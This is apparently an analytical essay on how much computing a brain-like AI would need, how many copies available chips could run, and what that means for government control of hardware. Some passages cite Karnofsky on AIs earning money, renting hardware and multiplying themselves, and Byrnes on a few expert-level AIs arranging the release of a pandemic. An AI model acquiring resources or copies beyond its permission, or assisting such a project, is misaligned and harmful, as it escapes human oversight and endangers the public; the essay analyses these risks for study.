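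Carlsmith makes the same point with the V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. But Carlsmith doesn't see how to turn this into a correction for the brain, and Byrnes says he offers no justification for his factor of 100.

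His bound doesn't strictly depend on that factor, because his synapse count, firing rate and FLOP per spike already give no more than 10^14 FLOP/s. The factor provides a margin in case those values are too low. If there are 10^15 synapses and each receives one spike per second, the total rises to 10^15 FLOP/s, and a hundredfold reduction lowers it to 10^13. If each spike also takes 100 FLOP, the total is 10^17, and the same reduction lowers it only to 10^15. One copy would then need about 12 of the gaming cards.

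Byrnes gives 75% odds that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run such an AI at human speed, and 85% odds that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both estimates also depend on a separate argument about memory. They apply three years after the method for building the AI becomes widely known, because he expects people to keep making the algorithm more efficient. He would allow more time for this if only a few people knew the method, and less if the AIs themselves helped. The first versions could therefore need much more hardware, which might give governments some control over the earliest users even if Byrnes is right about later versions.

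He also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that greatly reduces the brain's computing needs, and use brute force instead. "Unknown unknowns" come next, followed by a mistake in his argument about memory. Researchers might also settle on an algorithm in which a small part does all the useful work, although he thinks somebody would probably strip out the rest within three years.

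In June 2024, Byrnes added two corrections, both about memory. A reader had reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, so he raised his limit on the information an adult brain stores from about 10 GB to about 100 GB. He also admitted that he had not distinguished carefully between what a brain knows and the much larger storage capacity it may need in order to learn. He left his odds unchanged, partly because he had already allowed for errors of this kind.

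### A much higher forecast

According to Byrnes, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 3,000 times his own bound. The forecasts were of the computing power that an AI on a par with humans would need five years after its first demonstration.

Byrnes found only one specific argument for such a high number in the discussion on the site, which was that evolution should have brought the brain to within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. He replies that neurons use energy to carry signals, which involves no computation. Also, at the limit, the energy of one spike would be enough for millions of FLOP, and he doesn't believe that the brain does that much unavoidable work each time a neuron fires. This seems a good answer to the argument from physics, though it doesn't show that his own figure is right.

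Byrnes also suspects that some forecasters were imagining a very large language model, which might pass Metaculus's test without being able to do science like von Neumann. Kimi K2.6, a current language model, uses about 32 billion weights per token and needs roughly 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write 35 tokens per second for one user, over 100,000 times less than the Metaculus median. The median therefore looks high for the kind of system those forecasters may have had in mind. The comparison is only weak evidence about brain-like AI, because Kimi K2.6 doesn't learn as a brain does, and a model that matched people at everything might have to be larger or produce many more tokens.

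### What the estimates mean in chips

The next table converts four of the estimates into hardware, using Byrnes's figure for the RTX 4090 and 10^15 FLOP/s for the H100. It assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed.

| FLOP/s for one copy | Basis | RTX 4090 cards | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 1.2 | 0.1 |
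| 10^15 | Carlsmith's median | 12 | 1 |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 1,200 | 100 |

Programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed, and a brain-like algorithm could fall especially far short. Jacob Cannell, who has made his own estimates for such an AI, agrees with Byrnes that the brain handles about 10^14 spikes per second, but argues that ordinary graphics chips would need around 10^17 FLOP/s to process them. For some kinds of work, however, the table may overstate the number of gaming cards needed. Cannell puts the RTX 4090's peak at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s for multiplying large matrices, the operation AI chips do best.

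Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, one copy would need only a tenth of the 1,000 H100-equivalents used earlier as an illustrative detection limit. At peak speed, reaching that limit would take 10 copies at 10^17 FLOP/s, 1,000 copies at 10^15, or 10,000 copies at 10^14. A single copy would exceed it only if it needed more than 10^18 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's mechanistic range but well within what Beniaguev's network would imply.

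The answer depends most on how closely a program has to imitate real neurons. Carlsmith's combined uncertainty about the number of synapses and the firing rate changes the estimate by a factor of 100. Replacing the simplest model of a neuron with Beniaguev's network changes it by a factor of about 100 million. But the V100 example shows that someone who copies a machine's parts without understanding it can overestimate the computing power it needs by a factor of 200,000.

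The lower figures are more plausible if training is cheap because somebody has worked out the brain's learning algorithm, since they wouldn't have to simulate the membrane of every cell. But people can get an algorithm to work before they understand which parts of it matter, and Byrnes's main doubt about his estimate is that they might keep missing something important for years. During that time, each copy of the AI could need a thousand times more hardware than he expects, or about 100 H100s instead of a single gaming card.

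## Would a brain-like AI run well on ordinary graphics chips?

Converting an AI's FLOP/s into a number of chips assumes that the chips run at peak speed. Graphics chips reach that speed only when they multiply large, dense matrices, which makes up most of the computation in today's neural networks. Brains are much sparser. Each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the 86 billion others, and few of those connections carry a signal at any moment. If a brain-like AI had to be this sparse, most of a graphics chip's computing capacity might go unused, and one copy could need far more chips than its FLOP/s suggests.

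The problem is reading weights from memory, as it is for a language model serving a single user. A synapse stores the strength of its connection where it uses it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch it, but a chip imitating a synapse may have to fetch a weight for a single addition. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Jacob Cannell as saying that graphics chips in 2022 could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but read only about 10^12 bytes per second. To run at full speed, they need to do about 1,000 operations for each byte they read, but imitating a synapse involves only about one.

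### The dispute over memory

In the comments under Byrnes's post, Cannell described two ways to run 10^14 synapses on graphics chips. One is to fill in the missing connections with zeros so that the chip can use its fast matrix multiplication. Cannell thinks that even neighbouring neurons in the cortex have at most a tenth of their possible connections. The 10^14 synapses then become 10^15 matrix entries, and updating them 100 times a second gives his figure of 10^17 FLOP/s. The other way is to skip the zeros and fetch only the weights that spikes use. At one byte per spike, 10^14 spikes per second require reading 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 10^12 bytes per second, so this would take 100 cards.

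Those 100 cards could read the weights fast enough but don't have enough memory to hold them. Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, sees memory capacity as the main obstacle. The engineer assumes 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that every connection is updated 1,000 times a second. That would take 17 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, or about 48 after allowing for inefficiency. But 68 trillion connections take up 68 TB at one byte each, and 48 chips with 80 GB each hold less than 4 TB. The engineer's final estimate is 960 chips, which would cost perhaps $50 million in total.

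Byrnes replies that an AI needs to store what a brain knows, which takes much less than one number per synapse. He guesses that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could shrink to 100 GB with little loss and would still hold about 100 times more vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge than any person. Dividing by 100, he estimates about 1 GB for the roughly one tenth of the cortex that stores such things, and 10 GB for the whole cortex. As a check, he notes that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to 10 GB. Even his corrected limit of 100 GB is less than a hundredth of a bit per synapse.

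He suggests that the brain would use so many synapses to store so little because each synapse does its calculation where the information is stored, so a fact that takes part in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. For example, a program can store one edge detector and apply it across a whole image, but the visual cortex has to learn edge detection separately for each part of the visual field.

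The following table works out the memory and bandwidth under both assumptions, using RTX 4090s with 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1 TB per second:

| What the AI stores | Size | Cards needed to hold it | What the bandwidth allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's first limit on human knowledge | 10 GB | 1 | 1 card reads everything 100 times a second |
| His corrected limit | 100 GB | 5 | 5 cards read everything 50 times a second |
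| One byte for each of 10^14 synapses | 100 TB | About 4,200 | 10 to 100 cards keep up with 10^13 to 10^14 spikes a second |

The corrected limit no longer fits on one card. However, Byrnes also argues that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a hint before they remember something. If an AI worked the same way, its owner could keep most of the 100 GB in the PC's ordinary memory and only the active part on the card, so a single gaming PC might still be enough.

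Cannell thinks that compressing the brain's knowledge from 100 TB to 100 GB would increase the arithmetic, because a compact network has to use all its weights for every question, while a larger, sparser one can use only the few it needs. Byrnes tests this against GPT-3, which needs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it. He estimates that a tenth of the cortex does ten times as much arithmetic in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. So the compact network seems to need less arithmetic than the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's argument implies. The comparison is loose because it treats one GPT-3 token as roughly equal to one human thought.

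Byrnes admitted in 2024 that a brain may need extra capacity in order to learn, and his 100 GB figure leaves that out too. He suggests that the cortex keeps track of a vast number of unlikely ideas about the world in case evidence for one of them builds up. He guesses that this matters for less than 1% of spikes, and that for the rest an AI could consult a small, compressed store. This seems the weakest part of his case, because he gives no evidence for the 1% and the language models he compares the brain with don't keep learning while people use them.

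### What brain simulations have measured

Neuroscientists already simulate sparse, brain-like networks on chips. These simulations show how well the hardware runs such networks, though they don't learn and aren't AI systems.

The standard benchmark is a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with around 100,000 neurons and up to a billion synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since 2018, when the fastest systems couldn't run the model in real time. By 2023, a single RTX 4090 could run it 2.6 to 3.7 times faster than real time, depending on the software.

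In one second of simulated time, about 960 million spikes arrive at synapses in this model. At its best speed, the card handled about 3.5 billion of them per second. A whole brain, with 10^13 to 10^14 spike arrivals per second, would need roughly 2,800 to 28,000 cards at that rate, not counting the work of sending spikes between cards. Byrnes estimates that one card could do all of it. Part of the gap comes from the benchmark, which updates every neuron at least once every 0.1 milliseconds and so performs about as many neuron updates as synapse updates. A network this small may also leave much of the card unused.

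The whole-brain simulations do worse. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, ran 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of the same size on such a cluster, where each chip had 16 GB of memory and about the same bandwidth as an RTX 4090, 1 TB per second. The simulation took 65 seconds to cover one second of brain activity when neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second.

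Cutting the firing rate by more than three quarters thus reduced the time needed by less than half. A straight line through those two results suggests that the simulation would need almost 50 seconds even if no neuron fired. Lu and colleagues say the main limits are memory access and communication between chips. The model was also much simpler than the brain. Its neurons had at most about 1,000 inputs each on average, and spikes passed between them without delay.

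*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 trillion synapses in September 2026 on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer built from ordinary processors with some high-bandwidth memory attached. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' peak. Looking up synapses and delivering spikes to them kept the processors waiting for memory. The spikes also used the network between nodes inefficiently, because the average message was only 357 bytes and such networks work best with messages of several thousand bytes. Much of the engineering went into bundling these messages and sending them while the processors did other work.

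The model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and together those have about 2,700 TB. That is 27 times the 100 TB in the table, partly because a simulator has to record where each synapse leads as well as its strength. Feng and colleagues saved memory by generating the connections from random numbers whenever they are needed to deliver a spike. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. But generating connections this way works only because the synapses never change, so an AI that learned couldn't use it.

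Graphics chips have had particular trouble at this scale. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) states that nobody had yet reported graphics-chip software that could simulate simple spiking neurons across entire clusters of chips accurately enough for neuroscience.

This evidence supports Cannell's view of what happens when a chip has to follow the brain's wiring. It doesn't settle whether an AI would have to follow that wiring, and Byrnes would expect a copy of the neurons to be wasteful. Engineers have also found forms of sparsity that graphics chips handle well. Kimi K2.6 uses only about 3% of its weights for each token, but it picks them in large blocks, and the arithmetic within each block is dense. A brain-like algorithm might allow the same kind of rearrangement, but nobody can check until somebody has the algorithm.

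### Copies that stop sharing their weights

Adding a copy of a language model takes little extra hardware because all the copies use the same weights. A brain-like AI would probably change its weights as it worked, and Byrnes considers this kind of continuous learning essential for real general intelligence. Two initially identical copies that spent a month on different jobs would end up with different weights, and the hardware would have to store and read each set separately.

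An eight-H100 server, for example, can hold about 30 copies of Kimi K2.6 if they share weights, but only one if every copy has its own, so each copy would need about thirty times as much hardware. On a large rack, copies with separate weights would lose most of the saving from batching.

How much hardware a brain-like AI needs depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits its speed. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, one copy uses all the arithmetic capacity of a gaming card, so a second copy would need a second card. Cannell thinks a brain-sized network needs about 1,000 graphics chips, mostly because of memory, but that those chips could run about 1,000 copies of the same mind at around one kilowatt each. If every copy learned separately, each would need its own 1,000 chips and up to a megawatt of power.

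Learning may take more arithmetic as well. David Dalrymple, an AI researcher, estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. He says his figure would be much lower for a system that only used what it had already learned.

An operator could avoid some of the extra cost by keeping one shared set of base weights and storing only what each copy has changed. Companies already do this with fine-tuned language models, storing the changes in small add-on files called adapters. If each copy's changes were 1% of the size of the base weights, or 5 GB for Kimi K2.6, the eight-chip server could hold about 14 copies, half as many as with identical weights. The changes might stay small if a copy only had to learn the details of one job, but they might grow if it spent a year mastering a new science.

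The operator could also switch off learning in copies that do routine work, or regularly merge what the copies have learned into a new shared base. Merging is more valuable, since every copy would gain from the experience of all the others, but it's unclear whether it would work with a brain-like algorithm. For an operator who needs many copies of one skilled worker, the cheapest plan is probably to train a single copy and then freeze it.

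### Chips built more like brains

Neuromorphic hardware imitates neurons by placing memory next to computation and working on sparse signals. Senk and colleagues compare three such systems with graphics cards on the cortex benchmark. SpiNNaker 1, designed at the University of Manchester, uses many small, low-power processors. The other two consist of FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange.

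| System | Size | Speed relative to real time | Energy per spike arriving at a synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker 1 (2019) | 12 boards of 48 chips | 1× | 0.60 microjoules |
| IBM INC-3000 (2022) | 345 FPGA nodes | 4× | 0.28 microjoules |
| RTX 4090 (2023) | 1 card | 3.7× | 0.074 microjoules |
| neuroAIx (2023) | 35 FPGA boards | 20× | 0.048 microjoules |

The gaming card used less energy than two of the three special systems. The card benefits from a much newer manufacturing process, with a nominal feature size of 5 nanometres, against 28 for the FPGAs and 130 for SpiNNaker 1. The neuroAIx system is impressive for its age, but it needs 35 boards to run about five times faster than one card. Its main advantage is speed on a small network, which isn't evidence that a few boards could hold a brain-sized one.

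Even at the energy efficiency of neuroAIx, processing 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses per second would take between half a megawatt and five megawatts, while the brain uses 20 watts. Cannell expects the industry to move towards neuromorphic chips in the long run because of this gap, though he thinks the first human-level AI will run on graphics chips. Byrnes considers energy a minor issue because a machine that needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, less than the minimum wage where he lives. This is a good reason to think owners would put up with inefficient chips, up to a point. At a megawatt per copy, electricity would cost about $100 an hour.

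Newer neuromorphic systems are also far from the size of a brain. Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box about the size of a microwave oven. It supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. Reaching 10^14 synapses would take about 780 boxes and two megawatts. IBM's NorthPole chip keeps all its weights in memory next to its processors, and IBM has run a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 of them at very high speed. But each chip has only a little over 200 MB of this memory, so even Byrnes's 10 GB would take around 50 chips.

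Lu and colleagues considered the Loihi and SpiNNaker families, including SpiNNaker2, the successor to the Manchester system, for simulating a whole brain. The obstacles they saw were too little hardware and the uneven long-distance connections between neurons, which are as difficult for these chips as for graphics chips. So nobody has yet built a neuromorphic machine on which a brain-sized AI would clearly run better than on graphics chips.

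The chips people already own may also influence which algorithm they discover. Sara Hooker, the computer scientist who criticised training thresholds, argued in a 2020 essay that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better. She called this the "hardware lottery". Her best-known example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic method for training them by the 1980s, but it became widely used only after they found that graphics chips, designed for video games, ran it well.

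A researcher looking for a brain-like algorithm today will almost certainly test ideas on graphics chips and drop those that run too slowly. This could delay the discovery if the best algorithm needs different hardware. The first version to work would also probably run at least tolerably on graphics chips, since otherwise nobody would have noticed that it worked.

### What the answer means for control

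If one gaming card is enough to run a brain-like AI, the hardware is already in people's homes. Byrnes cites a report that 130,000 RTX 4090s had sold by January 2023, a few months after the card's release, and that most seemed to be going to individuals. Governments could restrict future cards, but they would have to find and collect the ones already sold.

Control would be easier if graphics chips can run a brain-like AI but each copy needs a thousand or more of them. Most individuals couldn't afford that many, though a company or a state could. The chips would also have to be close together, because the parts of one simulated brain exchange spikes constantly, and Feng and colleagues needed a supercomputer's network to keep up. A single copy would then be about as hard to spread across distant sites as a training run is today.

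A brain-like AI that needed a new kind of chip would give governments the most control at first. The chips would be scarce, a few firms would design them, and a government could require registration from the first sale. Limiting who manufactures them might be harder, because systems like neuroAIx do well with 28-nanometre chips, which many more factories can make than can make today's advanced AI chips. People could also run the AI slowly on graphics chips until they could get the new ones, and a slow copy is still useful for work without a deadline. If the new chips sold well, they could be as widespread within a few years as gaming cards are now.

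## How many copies could the training hardware run?

When a training run ends, the developer still has the chips, or a contract to rent them, and can use them to run the finished AI. The number of copies follows from three quantities:

copies = training FLOP ÷ (training time × FLOP/s per copy)

Training FLOP divided by training time gives the hardware's speed in FLOP per second. Dividing that speed by the FLOP per second one copy needs gives the number of copies. The formula assumes that the chips are busy throughout training, run copies as efficiently as they trained the model, and have enough memory for every copy. A developer who finishes the same run in one month rather than a year needs twelve times as many chips, which can then run twelve times as many copies.

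### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He drew on a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need. In his example, training takes 10^30 FLOP and running each copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s, so the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. If training lasted a year, the same hardware could run about 300 million copies for the following year. Karnofsky says this workforce would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

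He chose figures to fit an AI that arrives early, around 2036. He assumes each copy needs a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Changing only that figure to hers would cut the population to about 30 million, but he notes that using all her central assumptions would make the population larger than his estimate.

Few organisations could carry out such a run. Performing 10^30 FLOP in a year takes about 32 million H100s at full speed, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

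The formula gives smaller numbers for today's models. If a model was trained with 10^25 FLOP over three months and, like Kimi K2.6, needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to generate text for one user, the chips that trained it could generate text for about 600,000 users at once. This ignores the compute needed to process their prompts.

### Twenty years of growing up

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes observes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. The equivalent ratio in Karnofsky's example is about 300 million.

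Both examples can assume that running a copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s, so they differ only in training compute. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so training at that rate takes about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the European threshold for systemic risk, and also below the law's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers, would supply this much computing in about 46 days at full use. They could then run about 160 copies at human speed. Running around the clock, the copies would work as many hours as about 670 people on a 40-hour week.

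The computing power needed to run each copy cancels out of this calculation, because the computing needed for training is proportional to it. The number of copies is therefore the years of experience used in training divided by the years the training takes. Hardware that gets through 20 years of experience in 46 days is running one mind at about 160 times human speed, so it can run about 160 copies at human speed.

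| FLOP/s per copy | Training time | H100s needed | Copies they can run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 30 days | 24 | 240 |
| 10^14 | 46 days | 16 | 160 |
| 10^14 | 1 year | 2 | 20 |
| 10^15 | 30 days | 240 | 240 |
| 10^15 | 46 days | 160 | 160 |
| 10^15 | 1 year | 20 | 20 |

At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, training takes ten times as much hardware, but the number of copies stays the same for any given training time. A developer with only 16 H100s would need 15 months to train the AI and could then run 16 copies.

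The cancellation fails if an AI uses more computing while it learns than while it works. Dalrymple estimated 10^17 FLOP/s for a brain that is learning. Suppose a finished copy with learning switched off needed only 10^14 FLOP/s. Training would then take 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. Finishing in 46 days would require 16,000 H100s, which could then run 160,000 copies.

Memory can also lower the count. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 GB, which is plenty for 160 copies that share one set of weights. If every copy kept learning and had 100 GB of its own, Byrnes's corrected limit on what a person knows, only 12 would fit. If Cannell is right that a brain-sized network needs about 1,000 graphics chips, 16 couldn't run even one copy.

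### Could twenty years fit into a few weeks?

A single learner would have to live through its 20 years at 160 times human speed, and adding chips may not make it that fast. Byrnes suggests that a human thought lasts 0.3 seconds. At that speed, it would have to take about 2 milliseconds, but Epoch AI estimated a delay of about 5 milliseconds per token for a current language model. If each thought involved one such delay, a learner couldn't exceed about 60 times human speed, and its education would last four months. The chips would be idle for much of that time, and afterwards they could still run 160 copies. The comparison is loose, and engineers might well reduce the delay.

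The source of the experience may set a tighter limit. A computer can supply recorded text and video at any speed, and a simulated world can run faster than the real one. Conversations with people, laboratory experiments and practice with a physical robot can't go much faster than they do now.

The alternative is to split the learning, so that 160 learners each gain 46 days of experience and then combine what they have learned. Developers already train language models in roughly this way. Different groups of chips process different batches of text, and software merges the resulting weight adjustments after every step. This works because a model can learn from a page of chemistry and a page of law at the same time. Order matters more in a person's education, because a learner who hasn't mastered arithmetic gets little from a calculus lesson. Nobody knows how much of a brain-like AI's education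 could happen in parallel.

Byrnes points out that if training an AI takes only as much computing as running it for 20 years, and a gaming PC can run it, people could also train one from scratch on "abundant and untraceable hardware". Byrnes is right about the amount of computing, but a single PC would take about 20 years. Finishing in one year would take about 24 RTX 4090s working together to train one AI, and finishing in 30 days would take about 290. A small company could buy either number, but it would still need a way to speed up the learning or split it across the GPUs.

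### Why the two ratios differ so much

One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, is that human lives are too short to fully train a brain as large as ours. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power gets the best language model by using about 20 tokens of training text per weight. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a weight, and each 0.3-second thought as a token, childhood would ideally last about 19 million years. Early humans could not live that long, so evolution produced a large brain that gets little training for its size.

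Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts it explains most of the gap. He believes the brain's memory is much too small for the argument to work. At one byte per weight, 100 GB is 10^11 weights, and the same rule then gives about 19,000 years. That would explain a factor of roughly 1,000, but the gap is a factor of about 16 million. He also says people's skills tend to level off, which is hard to reconcile with a brain that has had far too little training, though he admits the evidence on ageing is mixed. Finally, he doubts that a rule for language models applies to the cortex at all.

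The 20 years might also leave out training that took place before birth. Byrnes describes, but mostly rejects, the view that evolution built so much fine-tuned machinery into the brain that a baby starts with something like the benefit of millions of lifetimes of training. If that view is right, a developer would have to rediscover that machinery, perhaps at great expense. Byrnes expects a small team could find the settings that matter by trial and error.

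If Shulman's explanation is even partly right, a developer can choose the ratio. Giving the AI 2,000 years of experience might make it more capable. That would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the European threshold, and finishing in 46 days would take 1,600 H100s, which could run 16,000 copies. So the lowest ratio is for the smallest training run that works, and a developer with more money might use more compute.

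### What a small start means

In Karnofsky's example, the developer finishes training with enough hardware to run a huge number of copies, while in Byrnes's it has enough for perhaps a few hundred. Running a million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each would take 100,000 H100s, about 6,000 times as many as the 16 in Byrnes's example.

Costs shift in the same way. At the 2024 prices in Heim and Koessler's study, about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, training would cost around $44,000, while running a million copies for a year would cost about $2.2 billion. Cheap training therefore makes the hardware for running copies matter more to anyone who wants a large population. Limiting that hardware could constrain them even when limiting training wouldn't, but it wouldn't stop them from running the first few hundred copies.

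The first population of copies could be larger than the formula gives, since developers run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs. A group that found a brain-like algorithm by experimenting on 1,000 H100s could start with 10,000 copies.

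A small population of copies could also pay for its own growth. At these prices, a copy costs about $2,200 a year to run, so one that earned $22,000 a year could pay for ten. Karnofsky expects AIs to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the chips they have. He also argues that keeping the number of AIs low wouldn't be safe by itself. Borrowing Shulman's phrase, he describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone able to rent enough computing could quickly create many more.

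Starting with few copies limits the group that makes the discovery far more than it limits a large company that learns of it later, because the company could copy the method and begin with millions of AIs on chips it already has.

### How many copies the world's chips could run

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power use of New York City. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* had raised the estimate to roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these would have been running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

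Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic rather than 16-bit, but says the choice seldom changes the result much. Most of its estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It also leaves out gaming cards, which would matter a great deal if Byrnes is right that a single card can run a human-level AI.

The next table applies the earlier estimates for brain-like AI to three sets of hardware, assuming peak speed and shared weights. For OpenAI, it uses Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

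| FLOP/s per copy | 16 H100s | OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | All running AI chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 160 | 17 million | 160 million |
| 10^15 | 16 | 1.7 million | 16 million |
| 10^17 | Less than one | 17,000 | 160,000 |

Memory bandwidth could reduce these numbers sharply. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes per second. If every copy had its own weights and had to fetch one byte per spike, at 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second, that bandwidth would support only 700,000 to 7 million copies.

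Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted populations of a similar size in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and that this number fit the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027. A million copies at ten times human speed would take 10 million H100s if one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s to work at human speed, or one million if it needs 10^14. OpenAI had more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, so his figure is plausible if copies need fairly little compute.

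Epoch AI estimates the world's capacity to run today's language models by supposing that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, ran a model like Kimi K2.6. Together they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second. The low figure is for prompts of 128,000 tokens and the high one for prompts of 8,000. That is enough for 14 million to 570 million simultaneous streams of text at 35 tokens per second each.

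These chips provided only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the true capacity was higher. It was probably less than two and a half times as high, because older chips are worse at this kind of work.

A stream is not equivalent to a human worker. It produces text faster than anyone can type, but if the model can't do a job, even a thousand streams can't replace a person who can. Each request in Epoch AI's calculation also ends after 1,000 tokens, while a worker has to keep track of a project for weeks. Long prompts are one way to give a model that kind of memory, so the lower end of the range is more relevant to long projects. Models that compute for longer on each task also need more tokens for the same work.

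Figures from technology companies give a rough idea of how many tokens skilled work can take. Epoch AI calculates that Meta's employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. One stream running nonstop produces about 3 million tokens a day, so an employee may use between a third of a stream and eight streams, and still does part of the job themselves. With long prompts, the GB200 and GB300 chips could support about 43 million people at Meta's rate, or 1.7 million at Apple's limit.

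In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

All these numbers are rising quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch AI for a rise from about 20 million AI chips in 2026 to about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million figure looks like Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents, not of individual chips.

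The capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while their peak 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity measure counts how many requests the chips could serve at once if each request has about 262,000 tokens of context already in memory, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this measure, one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip. In a check with a real model, though, the GB300 reached only about half of its predicted output. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here because it predicts that Nvidia's next generation will improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

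## What could one or a few copies add to a group that can hire experts?

A harmful project may need only one or a few copies of an AI, and these would probably run on too little hardware for inspectors to notice. How much this matters depends on what a few copies can do that the group running them couldn't already do.

People who want to cause harm can sometimes recruit scientists or hackers. The copies therefore have to be compared with those recruits:

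added risk = chance of success with a few expert-level copies − chance of success with the people the group could recruit

A government with its own weapons laboratories is already highly capable without AI, so a few copies can't add much. Somebody working alone has almost no capability without it. A group that can recruit would probably use both people and copies, so the comparison is between recruits with AI and recruits without it.

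### Byrnes's claim and the main objection

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes writes that one or a few AIs with von Neumann's ability to do original science could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new, deadly pandemic. He offers this as his impression and doesn't argue for it in detail.

Byrnes answers the counterargument that large, responsible organisations would have more and smarter AIs, and that only the balance of power matters. He replies that causing a pandemic takes a certain level of ability, however clever everyone else is. He adds that the large organisations might fail to use their AIs to protect the world. Governments, for example, have plenty of clever people and power but haven't banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

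The main objection is that such a project needs more than scientific ability. Somebody has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and test the results. Much of that work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Von Neumann advised the Manhattan Project, but it also employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running industrial plants, and a few more scientists of his ability couldn't have replaced them. The comparison is imperfect because a biological weapon doesn't need industry on that scale.

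Byrnes's AIs only have to "arrange" the work, so they could pay people to do it. But each person they hired might become suspicious and go to the police.

No existing model is known to match the AI Byrnes describes. In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported that there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself, bought materials for one or done unsupervised laboratory work to create a dangerous pathogen. The evidence we have comes from past weapons programmes and tests of weaker AIs.

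### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

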